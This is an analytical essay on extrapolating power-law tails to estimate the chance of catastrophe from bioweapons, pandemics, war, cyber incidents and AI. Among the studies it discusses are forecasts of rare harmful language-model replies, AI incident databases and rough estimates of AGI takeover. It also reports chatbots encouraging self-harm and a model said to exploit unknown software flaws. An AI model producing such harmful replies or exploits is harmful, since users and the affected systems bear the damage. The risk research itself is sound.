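In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) used power laws to estimate the chance that a biological weapon causes extinction. They call the method naive and give the results only as rough orders of magnitude.

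For terrorism, they took a tail exponent of 0.5 from earlier work on chemical and biological attacks. The chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is then

5,000,000,000^(−0.5) = 0.000014.

They assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that an attack this large would eventually lead to extinction, for example through the breakdown of society. That gives a probability of extinction of 1.4 in a million per year. For war, they used an exponent of 0.41, one new war every two years, a 10% chance that biological weapons cause the deaths in a war this large, and again a 10% chance of extinction. The result is 0.5 in a million per year.

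Both formulas start the power law at a single death, which fits neither set of data. Of the 42 bioterrorism incidents from 1972 to 2014 that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite, only the anthrax letters of 2001 killed anyone. If one attack in 42 is deadly, the terrorism estimate falls from 1.4 to about 0.03 in a million. The usual lists of wars include only those with at least 1,000 deaths. Starting the war curve at 1,000 deaths multiplies the chance of exceeding 5 billion deaths by 1,000^0.41, or about 17, which raises the war estimate to about 9 in a million.

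The 10% chance of extinction has even less data behind it. Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that to cause extinction, a disease would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and evade countermeasures. But they also list Native American peoples who lost 86%, 95% and 98% of their members after contact with European diseases. These cases show that disease can destroy most of a population, though some members of each people survived. The only mammal they name as driven extinct by disease is a species of rat on Christmas Island.

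In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) thinks that Millett and Snyder-Beattie offer little credible support for their estimates, and that power-law estimates of this risk face substantial difficulties. He mainly criticizes a much higher estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization) from engineered pandemics by 2100 at 1 in 30. Thorstad observes that even the most favourable published power-law estimate is orders of magnitude lower. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's two figures together come to about 0.02% per century, well over a hundred times lower than Ord's.

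So anyone who believes Ord's figure needs reasons other than the power law, such as evidence that biotechnology will soon make much deadlier attacks possible. Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider new technology the main source of future risk and say their historical models leave it out. Thorstad replies that the case for expecting such attacks is weak. He cites experts who expect attackers to use imperfect pathogens and crude methods of spreading them, and a specialist who concluded that the Soviet bioweapons programme never produced a weapon that could change the outcome of a battle.

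For natural pandemics, Thorstad doubts that 10,000 repetitions of COVID-19 would include a single existential catastrophe. Steven Byrnes, commenting on the essay, objected that one should imagine 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of them far more lethal. Byrnes is right about the reference class, but the historical record does not show what share of pandemics would be lethal enough to cause an existential catastrophe.

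### Pandemics that kill most people

In a 2021 conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extend a pandemic curve to events that kill most of the world population. They estimate that such a pandemic now has a return period of less than 12,000 years if a vaccine or treatment takes one year to develop, which means a chance of at least 0.8% per century.

One can roughly reproduce the figure from the 1918 influenza, which killed 5.7 people per thousand per year. Its return period in their later paper is 400 years. An epidemic that killed half of humanity in one year would be 88 times as intense. With the abstract's tail exponent of 0.705, it would be about 23 times as rare (88^0.705), which gives a return period of about 9,400 years. The same calculation gives about 15,000 years for an epidemic that killed everyone within a year.

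The estimate therefore assumes that the power law continues to intensities about a hundred times higher than any since 1600. It also assumes that a disease can spread to most people and kill them before anyone has a treatment, and that people do not slow its spread by avoiding each other. The 400-year figure predates the journal's correction of the yearly counts. If the abstract contains the same error, the return period could be about twice as long.

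### Counting catastrophes of every kind

In *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt combined lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. He found 17 events that killed at least 1% of the world population in less than a decade. Eleven happened after 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. Six of the eleven were famines, three were epidemics and two were the world wars.

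Steinhardt also found that the frequency of these events is roughly inversely proportional to their severity, which corresponds to a tail exponent of 1. A catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity would then have a 0.2% chance of occurring each year. Extending this relationship to 100% of humanity gives 0.02% a year, or 2% per century, close to the figure from Clauset's war curve.

But the rate of 2% a year for events above 1% comes from the events since 1500, while the slope depends heavily on older ones. The largest event since 1500 is the Second World War, at 3.1%. The only two events above 10% are both older: the Plague of Justinian, at 14.9%, and the Black Death, at 27.2%. One can apply the Hill estimator to the percentages in Steinhardt's table and extend each slope to 100%, keeping the same rate.

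| Source of the slope | Tail exponent | Chance of losing everyone, per century |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's rule | 1 | 2% |
| All 17 events | 1.4 | 0.4% |
| The 11 events since 1500 | 2.7 | 0.001% |

With so few events, none of these slopes is precise. The older events probably make the tail look too heavy, because many medieval famines that killed 1 or 2% of humanity are missing from the historical record. In the published version, *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt also suspects reporting bias, since catastrophes seem to become more frequent around 1500 and again around 1900. The events since 1500 probably make the tail look too thin, because five centuries is a short time to observe something like the Black Death.

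The list also mixes causes with very different limits. Most of the recent events are famines, and a famine ends once the population has fallen to what the food supply can support. Adding more famines to the data makes the slope estimate look more precise but adds little information about a war or disease that could kill everyone.

### Low estimates as priors

Grilo's preferred estimate in an earlier analysis was 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year, or one extinction by war in about 16 trillion years. Clare considered this too low to be credible in a world with about 12,000 nuclear warheads, research on biological weapons and military interest in AI. Almost no evidence about present dangers could raise such a small starting estimate to a level worth worrying about.

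Grilo replied that the figure was only a prior, a probability based on past death tolls before considering anything specific to the present, and not a best guess of the actual risk. Grilo still thinks that justifying a high estimate would take extraordinary evidence, because the tail for 1400 to 2000 suggests a negligible risk even though weapons improved in those years too. A separate estimate for nuclear war, based on how such a war might unfold, came to 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year.

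Grilo's estimate of 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year is too low even as a prior, though it is fair to distinguish a prior from a best guess. Raising it to 1 in 100,000 a year would take new evidence that is about 160 million times as likely if an extinction-level war is coming as if it is not. A prior that low is justified only if the past death tolls support such confidence, and Grilo's own results vary too widely for that. Even a 0.1% chance that Clauset's power law holds all the way to extinction would raise the prior to about 2 in 10 million a year, nearly three million times higher than Grilo's.

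### Averaging over models

If several models could be right and each gives a different probability, the overall probability is

P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + …,

where each weight w is the chance that the model is right, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose one model is the power law, with a 1.7% chance of extinction by war per century, and the other is Grilo's steep fit, with a chance of about 1 in a billion.

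| Weight on the power law | Average chance per century |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 0.02% |
| 0.01% | 0.0002% |

The second model contributes so little to these averages that the table would look the same if its chance of extinction were zero. Each average is effectively 1.7% multiplied by the weight on the power law. To get an average below 1 in a million, one would have to be more than 99.99% sure that the power law stops holding at some size short of extinction.

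In Grilo's analysis of combatant deaths, 33 of the fits with the lowest chances of extinction averaged about 1 in 9 trillion a year. Adding one fit with a chance of 0.022% raised the average to 1 in 155,000. Grilo saw this as a reason to use the median, which a few high values barely affect, and argued that taking the mean discards the information in very low predictions. Medians often work well for combining many forecasters' opinions, but rival models of the same process are different because only one of them can be right about the tail. If a model with a 10% chance of being right gives a 1% risk, the total risk is at least 0.1%, however small the other models' figures are.

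This is also why Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that uncertainty about a very small risk usually means a larger risk. The argument is sound as long as the heavy-tailed model deserves the weight it is given, but one can make almost any risk look serious by inventing a model that gives a high enough probability.

Giving equal weight to every distribution in a software library is hard to defend, since the programmers did not choose them as theories of war. The data can rule out the most extreme ones. In Grilo's fits to the years since 1400, the highest 5% put the annual chance of conflicts killing more than a tenth of humanity at 5.9% or more. At that rate, we would expect about 35 such years among the 601 in the data, but conflicts killed at most 1% of humanity in the worst year on record. These fits should therefore get practically no weight, and the equally weighted mean of 0.59% a year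 is far too high.

Clauset's power law passes the same test. It predicts only about 0.06 wars per century with 800 million battle deaths, a tenth of today's population, so the absence of such wars from 181 years of data is unsurprising. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman found that a log-normal distribution fits the sizes of wars about as well, so the data do not show how much weight the power law should get.

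The probability that the power law holds up to extinction has to come from judgements about how a war or pandemic could kill the last billions of people. The case for a low probability is strong, because armies fall apart, diseases run out of people to infect, and some people live in very isolated places. But putting it below 1 in 10,000 seems much too confident. Changing it from 1% to 10% raises the estimated risk tenfold, and no calculation from past death tolls can show which figure is right.

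### A record that only survivors can keep

If a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it. If 1,000 worlds each had a 1% risk of extinction per year, about 134 would still have people after 200 years. Historians in all 134 would find no extinction in their records, just as they would in a world with no risk.

Grilo rejects an extinction risk of 5% a year because humanity would then have had almost no chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000. The conclusion is right, but survival alone is weak evidence for it, since anyone able to look back must find that humanity survived. The absence of wars that killed a tenth or a half of humanity in a year is better evidence, because the distributions with a 5% yearly extinction risk predict many such wars, and people could have survived to record them.

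Survivorship can also distort the record of near-extinctions. Suppose that a type of catastrophe follows a Poisson process, with an average of 2 events over the period the record covers, and that each event has a 20% chance of killing everyone. Surviving worlds will have an average of 1.6 events on record, only slightly below the true average of 2. If each event instead has a 95% chance of killing everyone, the recorded average falls to 0.1. The record therefore understates the frequency of a catastrophe more severely when people are less likely to survive it.

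The extinctions of other species partly avoid this problem, because humans can study their fossils. Steinhardt cites a rate of about one extinction per species per million years, which is 0.01% per century. Ord, as Thorstad quotes him, argues that a natural extinction risk above 0.1% per century is incompatible with how long humanity and similar species have lasted. Both figures are good reasons to think natural pandemics and other natural disasters are unlikely to end humanity in any given century.

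We can learn little from them about nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, which no earlier species faced. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years and, even if survivorship were not a problem, van Dantzig's bound would let us conclude from that period without an extinction only that the yearly risk is probably below about 4%.

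## Where AI-related data allow a tail to be fitted

AI has not caused a global catastrophe, so there are no death tolls from one to fit. But researchers have thousands of observations of some smaller-scale quantities, such as the probability that a chatbot gives a harmful reply, or the number of companies that one cyber incident affects.

### Rare replies from language models

A language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots, generates text partly at random, so the same query may get many harmless replies and occasionally a harmful one. Developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries before release, and users then send it billions. The tests therefore probably miss the most dangerous queries.

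Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate how dangerous those queries will be. For each test query they measure the probability p that the model's reply shows some unwanted behaviour. This is informative even if every reply in the test was harmless, because a query with a p of one in a thousand is closer to causing trouble than one with a p of one in a billion. They then convert p into a score:

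ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The score grows without limit as p approaches 1, so a line through the scores never gives a probability above 1, however far it is extended. Cirillo and Taleb's transformation likewise keeps extrapolated death tolls from exceeding the world population.

Next, they take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. They fit a straight line,

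ln P(score > ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative. The score that one query in n exceeds is then −(ln n + b)/a, and n can be much larger than the number of queries in the test.

The straight line assumes an exponential tail (ξ = 0), although the limit theorem for maxima allows other values of ξ. Jones and colleagues defend this choice by citing the accuracy of the forecasts and an analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training.

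If the line holds, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. For example, if one test query in 100 has a p above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a p above 10⁻⁴, the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and it shrinks by a third again with every further tenfold increase.

| One query in | has a p above |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 |
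| 100,000 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 |

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries on each of 19 harmful topics. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these tests, p was the probability of a single fixed sentence, which researchers can calculate without generating thousands of replies.

The forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A bell curve fitted to all the scores was wrong by 2.4, a factor of about 250, so using only the tail helped. The tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that percentage and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The tail forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.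 Underestimates matter because they give developers false confidence.

The results depend heavily on which queries are in the test, since only ten of them determine the line. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often p exceeds a fixed level, with an average error of 0.80 orders of magnitude. Averaging the forecasts from many random test sets reduced the error to 0.38. About half of the error therefore came from the random choice of queries, and a developer with a single small test set cannot average it out.

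A smaller experiment, which involved generating many replies to each query and counting those with useful harmful content, had a lower average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. But it extended only to 10,000 queries.

None of the tests went more than about three orders of magnitude beyond the data, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would take six. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue because the extra distance is small on a logarithmic plot, but the plot would look the same if the tail bent beyond the tested range. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, whereas real users find new uses for a model, and people who want harmful replies change their queries when the old ones fail.

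*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a similar success using 30% of 7,725 queries to forecast the worst of the remaining 70%. This is a much easier test, because the second set is only 2.3 times as large as the first. The queries are also paraphrases of 309 originals, 25 of each, so with a random split almost every original probably has paraphrases in both sets.

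Researchers can sometimes avoid extrapolation altogether. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that finds inputs above successively higher severity thresholds and estimates how common they are among ordinary inputs. If one input in 100 exceeds the first threshold and one in 100 of those exceeds the second, the probability of exceeding the second is 1 in 10,000, and the researchers have actual examples. This is possible because researchers can query a model many times, whereas nobody can rerun a century of wars. However, such methods deliberately cause many failures, which could be dangerous if the failures are severe.

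### Changing the model to fit the forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined why forecasts from the ten highest scores go wrong. They divide the error into three parts:

- Chance variation in the highest scores. With ten scores, this makes the forecast too high on average, which may explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated.
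- Curvature. If the tail is heavier than exponential, the line is too low further out, and if it is lighter, the line is too high.
- Rare kinds of input that the test happens to lack. These make the forecast too low, sometimes by a large margin.

In one of the experiments, a rare and more dangerous kind of prompt made up 0.32% of the total. A test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none, while a set of 891 contains almost three on average. If the test set contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts and provide no information about the rare ones. This is the problem of a separate mechanism that does not yet appear in the record, and it arises here even though the larger set is only 20 times the size of the test set.

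Forecasts for real prompts had the same kind of error. Schwarzer and Niekum used real users' prompts that had been marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. Jones and colleagues had produced all the queries on a topic from a single instruction, so their queries were probably more alike than real users' prompts, and easier to forecast.

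Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly split a set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large one, forecast the highest scores in the large set from the small one, and adjust the model to reduce the squared error. This training could make a model more predictable by making it worse. In a trial without a safeguard against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of the failure they were studying rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. They therefore let a score influence the training only when the adjustment would lower that score.

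With this safeguard, the squared error fell by a factor of about 60 for a language model that had to keep a password secret, which makes the typical error nearly eight times smaller. Training that only reduced the risk cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6. For a simulated agent that had to avoid traps, the method cut it by a factor of 14, but ordinary training for better performance cut it by a factor of 15. A gentler version of the method, applied to the toxic prompts, cut it by a factor of 3.2.

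These results are good for forecasting, but they do not make extrapolation safer in general. The training data included the rare kinds of input, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested the models only on kinds in that data. A developer has to know about a rare kind of failure before this method can address it. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, and they leave tests on leading models to future work.

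### Cyber losses

Insurance claims for cyber incidents measure actual damage. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used claims from 2020 to 2024 to estimate how often a cyber catastrophe larger than any in those years will occur. Only four incidents in that period cost about a billion dollars or more, which is too few to fit a tail. The researchers therefore had a language model sort the claims by cause, and found more than 150 smaller incidents that each affected at least two organizations.

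The claims did not reveal the full economic losses, so Henderson and colleagues measured each incident's size by the number of organizations that filed a claim, and corrected for how many claims they had from each year. A power law with a density exponent of 1.74 fits these counts (p = 0.52). The tail exponent is 0.74 and ξ is about 1.35, so incidents at least ten times as large are 5.5 times as rare. Earlier studies of cyber losses found tail exponents of 0.6 to 0.7, according to *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024).

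They fitted the curve to 10,000 resampled versions of the data and averaged the return periods. The largest incident from 2020 to 2024 by this measure was the breach of MOVEit, a file-transfer program.

| Size compared with MOVEit | Average return period | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4.2 years | 2.9 |
| 10 times | 28 years | 40 |
| 100 times | 206 years | 621 |

Valuing MOVEit at $2 billion, they conclude that a $200 billion loss should occur about every 206 years. The average is misleading, because the resampled fits with the thinnest tails give extremely long return periods and pull it up. Starting from 4.2 years and using the best-fitting exponent gives

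4.2 × 10^(2 × 0.74) = 127 years.

The chance of at least one such incident in a century is then about 55%, compared with 38% for a return period of 206 years. But a log-normal curve and a power law with a gradual cut-off fit the data about as well, and both would give a lower probability of such an incident. Henderson and colleagues kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst case.

### Whether small and large cyber incidents belong together

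The estimate assumes that incidents with a few victims and those with thousands come from one distribution. There is some reason to believe this, since both often spread through software that many companies share. All four known billion-dollar incidents are among the ten with the most victims, but cost and number of victims correspond only loosely. The most expensive of the four, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024, ranks third by number of victims, and another ranks seventh.

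The dollar figure changes considerably if losses do not grow in proportion to the number of victims. If losses grew as the number of victims to the power of 0.8, because large incidents cost less per victim, an incident with 100 times as many victims as MOVEit would cost $80 billion instead of $200 billion. With a power of 1.2, it would cost about $500 billion. Even the losses from known incidents are disputed. Henderson and colleagues use $1.7 billion for CrowdStrike, while *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of tens of billions for the United States alone.

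Henderson and colleagues' curve can be tested more directly against past incidents. It predicts an incident at least ten times the size of MOVEit about once every 28 years. For comparison, they use a list of 24 cyber catastrophes that Johansmeyer (2026) compiled in *Rewriting History*. With MOVEit valued at $1 billion, the list contains nine incidents that large between 1998 and 2026. If the true rate were one in 28 years, the chance of nine or more in that period would be about one in a million.

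Henderson and colleagues reply that 82% of the losses on the list date from 1998 to 2004. With CrowdStrike's $1.7 billion as the benchmark instead, only one incident since 2005 was ten times as large, which agrees with the curve. This is a fair defence of the curve for recent years, but it means the process has not been stationary. Five years of claims cannot show whether conditions like those around 2000 could return.

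Conditions have also changed since the period the claims cover. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. According to Trout and colleagues, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser without human help. Attackers with such tools could make large incidents more common, and defenders could use them to repair the flaws first, but the fitted exponent reflects neither effect.

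Other researchers have modelled extreme cyber events one scenario at a time. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* describes six such scenarios as large but generally insurable, with significant uncertainty. Henderson and colleagues give the range of modelled losses as $0.7 billion to $35 billion, well below their own figure of $200 billion. The two approaches are hard to compare because a scenario gives the size of a loss, but its frequency has to be estimated separately.

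### AI incident databases

Several databases collect reports of harm involving AI, from wrongful arrests to crashes of self-driving cars. They contain enough entries to fit a tail, but most lack a usable measure of the size of the harm.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker had 1,498 incidents in June 2026. It rates the severity of each from 0 to 5 for ten types of harm. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) point out in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* that these ratings only put incidents in order. The step from 1 to 2 need not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a rating of 1 and only ten have a rating of 5.

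Fitting a tail to such ratings requires an assumption about how much harm increases with each step, and the result depends on that assumption. Suppose the remaining 322 incidents are all rated from 2 to 4. Then about one in 33 of the 332 incidents rated at least 2 is rated 5. If each step means ten times as much harm, the tail exponent is about 0.5 and ξ is about 2. If each step means twice as much harm, ξ is about 0.6. The same ratings are therefore compatible with either an infinite or a finite mean. The top rating also has no upper limit, so a loss of $100 million and a loss of $100 billion could both be rated 5.

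Counting victims does not solve the problem, because a database entry is not always a single event. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched one database for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the 2025 cases must come from three entries that each summarize many conversations. Such an entry would look like one enormous event in a tail fit, just as a century of separate campaigns can look like one war.

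Most of the databases also depend on news coverage. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, warn that these databases contain too few minor incidents and too many prominent ones. As with the list of epidemics, such gaps make the tail look heavier than it is. If the true tail exponent is 1, and each tenfold increase in size doubles the chance that an incident gets reported, the exponent in the database will be 1 − log₁₀ 2, or about 0.7, and the apparent ξ will be 1.4 instead of 1.

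Changes over time are equally hard to interpret, because a rise in reports can come from more harm, more use of AI or more attention from journalists. Abraham and colleagues studied self-driving cars because companies that test them in California must report collisions and miles driven, which provides a check on the news reports. Most types of AI harm have no such check. The database had only 75 incidents over more than ten years, added an average of 170 days late. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which analyses 1,901 incidents, adds that the databases favour large, English-speaking companies, and that its data do not include the incidents' costs.

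### Missing loss data and the fear of heavy tails

Insurers normally estimate severe losses from past claims, but *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) notes that no systematic claims history exists yet for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Its severity estimates therefore come from scenarios, with records of cyber losses and software failures as a rough check on their scale. It compares this situation to the early years of cyber, terrorism and pandemic insurance.

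Trout and colleagues, a group led by an AI insurance company, see "signs of thickening tails". In 2022 a typical case was an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google over false statements from Google's AI search that had allegedly cost the solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families were also suing AI companies over deaths. Trout and colleagues conclude that losses could become heavy-tailed if nobody tries to control the largest ones.

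The conclusion is plausible, but a rising maximum is weak evidence for it. By their own rough index, incidents doubled each year from 2023 to 2025. Under a power law with a tail exponent of 1, quadrupling the number of events typically makes the largest about four times as large, even if the distribution has not changed. They also estimate that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over those two years, though they consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. The change in what AI systems are allowed to do is a better reason to expect larger losses than the list of lawsuits.

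More data may not help as much as it did in other kinds of insurance. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so a claims record would describe systems that companies have already replaced.

Many losses could also occur at once, since three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. If 1,000 insured businesses each have a 1% chance of a loss per year, and the losses are independent, the insurer will pay about ten claims a year and almost never more than 20. If all 1,000 rely on one model, and the losses occur only when it fails, the insurer will pay nothing in 99% of years and 1,000 claims in the other 1%. The average is still ten claims a year, but the first five years of records have a 95% chance of showing no losses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) concludes that ordinary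 insurance cannot cover the failure of a shared model, because the losses are not independent and the possible total keeps growing with the number of users.

### From these quantities to deaths

None of these studies extrapolates a number of deaths. The language model forecasts give the probability of a certain kind of reply. To get from there to a yearly rate of events with more than x deaths, one would have to multiply

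queries per year × P(harmful reply) × P(someone succeeds in using it) × P(deaths > x, given success).

The forecasts help only with the second factor. If one query in 10 billion led to a harmful reply and people sent a trillion queries a year, there would be 100 such replies a year. Whether those replies led to no deaths or to millions would depend on the last two factors, and there aren't thousands of observations of either to fit a tail to.

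The cyber study is closer to real damage, but it counts companies and converts the counts into dollars, and an outage can cost billions of dollars without killing anyone. Its range also ends far below a global catastrophe. Trout and colleagues set the threshold for what they call societal-scale risks at $50 billion, and cite an estimate of about $20 trillion for American losses from COVID-19. That is about 100 times the largest loss in the cyber extrapolation, $200 billion, yet COVID-19 killed well under 1% of humanity.

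## Whether tail extrapolation can support a probability of AI-caused catastrophe

Several people have extended the curve for war deaths to a war that kills everyone. Doing the same for AI would mean fitting a tail to the deaths that AI systems have caused so far, then reading off the chance of a much larger event. For the result to mean anything,

1. AI-caused harms must form one population on one scale;
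2. enough of them must lie above a threshold to fit a tail;
3. the process that produces them must be stable;
4. the largest harms must arise in the same way as the smaller ones.

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* includes such a calculation among many rough estimates of the risk from superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that surpasses people across a wide range of tasks. Its author, Freitas-Groff, put little trust in the result, but the attempt is a useful test of these assumptions.

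### One population on one scale

AI systems have contributed to deaths in very different ways. Self-driving cars have hit people, and families blame chatbots for the deaths of relatives. A future catastrophe might instead be an engineered disease, a war between autonomous weapons, or an AI system that its developers can no longer control. All of these are hard to see as smaller and larger versions of the same kind of event.

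A mixture of causes can still have a power-law tail, as the combined data for all disasters do. But the cause that matters most for the largest events may be almost absent from the data. Suppose that 99.9% of fatal incidents are ordinary accidents with a tail exponent of 2, that the other 0.1% come from a more dangerous source with an exponent of 0.5, and that both tails start at one death. Then

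P(deaths > x) = 0.999 × x^(−2) + 0.001 × x^(−0.5).

If an average of one incident in 1,000 came from a dangerous source and the rest were ordinary accidents, accidents would account for most events with up to about 100 deaths. But the dangerous source would make an event with a million deaths about a million times as likely as it would be from accidents alone. A record of 1,000 incidents would have a 37% chance of including none from that source.

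The result also depends on what one counts as harm. Freitas-Groff counted the victims of AI incidents in three ways, fitted a power law to each count, and extrapolated each fit to 8 billion victims.

| Victims counted | Chance that a serious incident reaches 8 billion |
|---|---|
| People killed directly | 1 in 200 million |
| People killed directly or indirectly | 1 in 3 million |
| People killed or repressed | 1 in 76,000 |

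The last figure is almost 2,700 times the first, although all three come from one database.

### Enough events above a threshold

Freitas-Groff found at most a few dozen incidents in which AI systems had killed people, and considered fewer than ten the most reasonable count. Belzile and Davison suggest a minimum of about 20 events above the threshold. None of the fitted distributions passed a goodness-of-fit test. The power laws gave a yearly chance of 0.002% to 0.01% that AI would kill 8 billion people, while the normal and log-normal curves gave zero. One yearly figure was higher than the chance for all AI companies since 1982 combined, which Freitas-Groff calls a fluke of the fit.

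AI incidents are becoming more common, which will provide more data, but estimates of the probability of 8 billion deaths would still be imprecise. With ten events and an estimated ξ of 1, the 95% interval for ξ runs from about −0.2 to 2.2, so we would not know whether the tail has a finite maximum. With a thousand events, the interval would narrow to about 0.88 to 1.12. But if the threshold were 80 deaths, 8 billion would be eight orders of magnitude above it, and extrapolating that far would leave a hundredfold range in the probability even with this narrower interval. For comparison, 8 billion is less than three orders of magnitude above the battle deaths of the Second World War.

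### A stable process

The systems that produce the harms are changing quickly. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines AI models' scores on many tests into one number. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes it, finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem in steps before answering. The highest score among non-reasoning models rose by only 6 points a year. The best model of September 2024 scored about 137. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, which is above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

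Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration in three of four measures. The exception was based on coding tests that give models only five attempts and no outside tools. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. A higher score on the index therefore does not translate directly into a greater ability to do useful work or harm.

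Rapid technical change does not necessarily alter the tail of a distribution. The wars Clauset studied look as if a single process produced them, even though weapons changed enormously, so the tail for AI harms may not be changing either. But his data on 95 wars could not rule out that the rate of large wars had halved, and nobody has a comparable series for deaths caused by AI.

Another option is to include the trend in the model, as climate researchers do when they let the distribution of temperatures shift with global warming. For AI, this would require knowing how the size of harms depends on capability, including at levels no system has reached. A mistake about that relationship could make the estimate badly wrong. If the typical size of a harm doubled every year and ξ were 1, the chance of a very large event would be about 1,000 times higher in the next decade than in the last.

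### What ten quiet years rule out

Even without a fitted tail, we can use the absence of a catastrophe to limit the plausible rate. By van Dantzig's bound, ten years without an AI-caused catastrophe are compatible, at the 95% level, with any constant rate up to ln(20)/10, or about 0.3 a year (one every 3.3 years). Few people believe the rate is anywhere near that high, but ten years without a catastrophe don't rule it out.

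If the danger is growing, the record is even less informative. If the rate doubles every year, ten years without an event provide only about as much exposure as two years at the latest rate, so the upper bound on that rate rises to 1.5 a year.

Freitas-Groff applied the same reasoning to inventions instead of years. If n past inventions seemed capable of causing extinction and none did, the probability per invention at which such a clean record would have only a 1% chance is

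1 − 0.01^(1/n).

This bound is 37% with ten broad categories of threatening invention and 5% with about 90 separate inventions. It therefore depends heavily on choices such as whether to count the atomic and hydrogen bombs as one invention or two.

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that another year without a catastrophe is as consistent with a theory that predicts doom as with one that predicts safety, so people who start with different beliefs will not converge. Other evidence may even push them further apart. If an AI system finds many unknown security flaws, some people will conclude that AI capabilities are advancing faster than our ability to control them, while others will expect the shock to lead to better regulation.

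Whether years without a catastrophe are informative depends on the theories being compared. Ten such years are about 20 times as likely if AI is safe as if catastrophes occur at a rate of 0.3 a year, but only 1.1 times as likely if the alternative is a rate of 0.01. If the danger begins only at a level of capability that no system has reached, the ten years are equally likely either way. Many of the people most worried about AI hold a view of this kind, so the essay is right about the main dispute. But its claim that a thousand years of safe AI would not settle the matter goes too far, because a thousand years without a catastrophe would be about 22,000 times as likely if AI is safe as if catastrophes occurred at a constant rate of 0.01 a year.

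### Borrowing the curve of a wider class

Forecasters who lack AI data can treat AI as one more source of catastrophe and apply the historical curve to all sources together. Steinhardt's rate of 0.2% a year for catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity gives a 5% chance over 25 years. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, he adds 10 percentage points for AI.

The 5% comes from the curve, but the extra 10 points are Steinhardt's personal judgement. He bases them on AI's abilities to copy itself, adapt quickly and coordinate in groups, traits it shares with past causes of catastrophe and extinction. He also notes that none of the many technologies people have developed has yet caused a catastrophe on this scale, which supports a lower figure. If AI catastrophes followed his rule that events ten times as severe are ten times as rare, the extra 10 points would imply a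 1% chance that AI kills everyone within 25 years. But his class consists of wars, famines and epidemics, which provide little evidence about whether AI catastrophes would follow that rule.

Borrowing a tail curve from another kind of catastrophe would also make the absence of AI-caused catastrophes seem far more informative. If no AI-caused event in the past ten years killed as many as 8,000 people, a millionth of humanity, then the rate of such events is probably below 0.3 a year. Combining that limit with the borrowed tail exponent would give an upper bound on the annual rate of extinction.

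| Source of the tail exponent | Exponent | Upper bound for extinction, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Corral's power law for epidemics | 0.34 | 0.3% |
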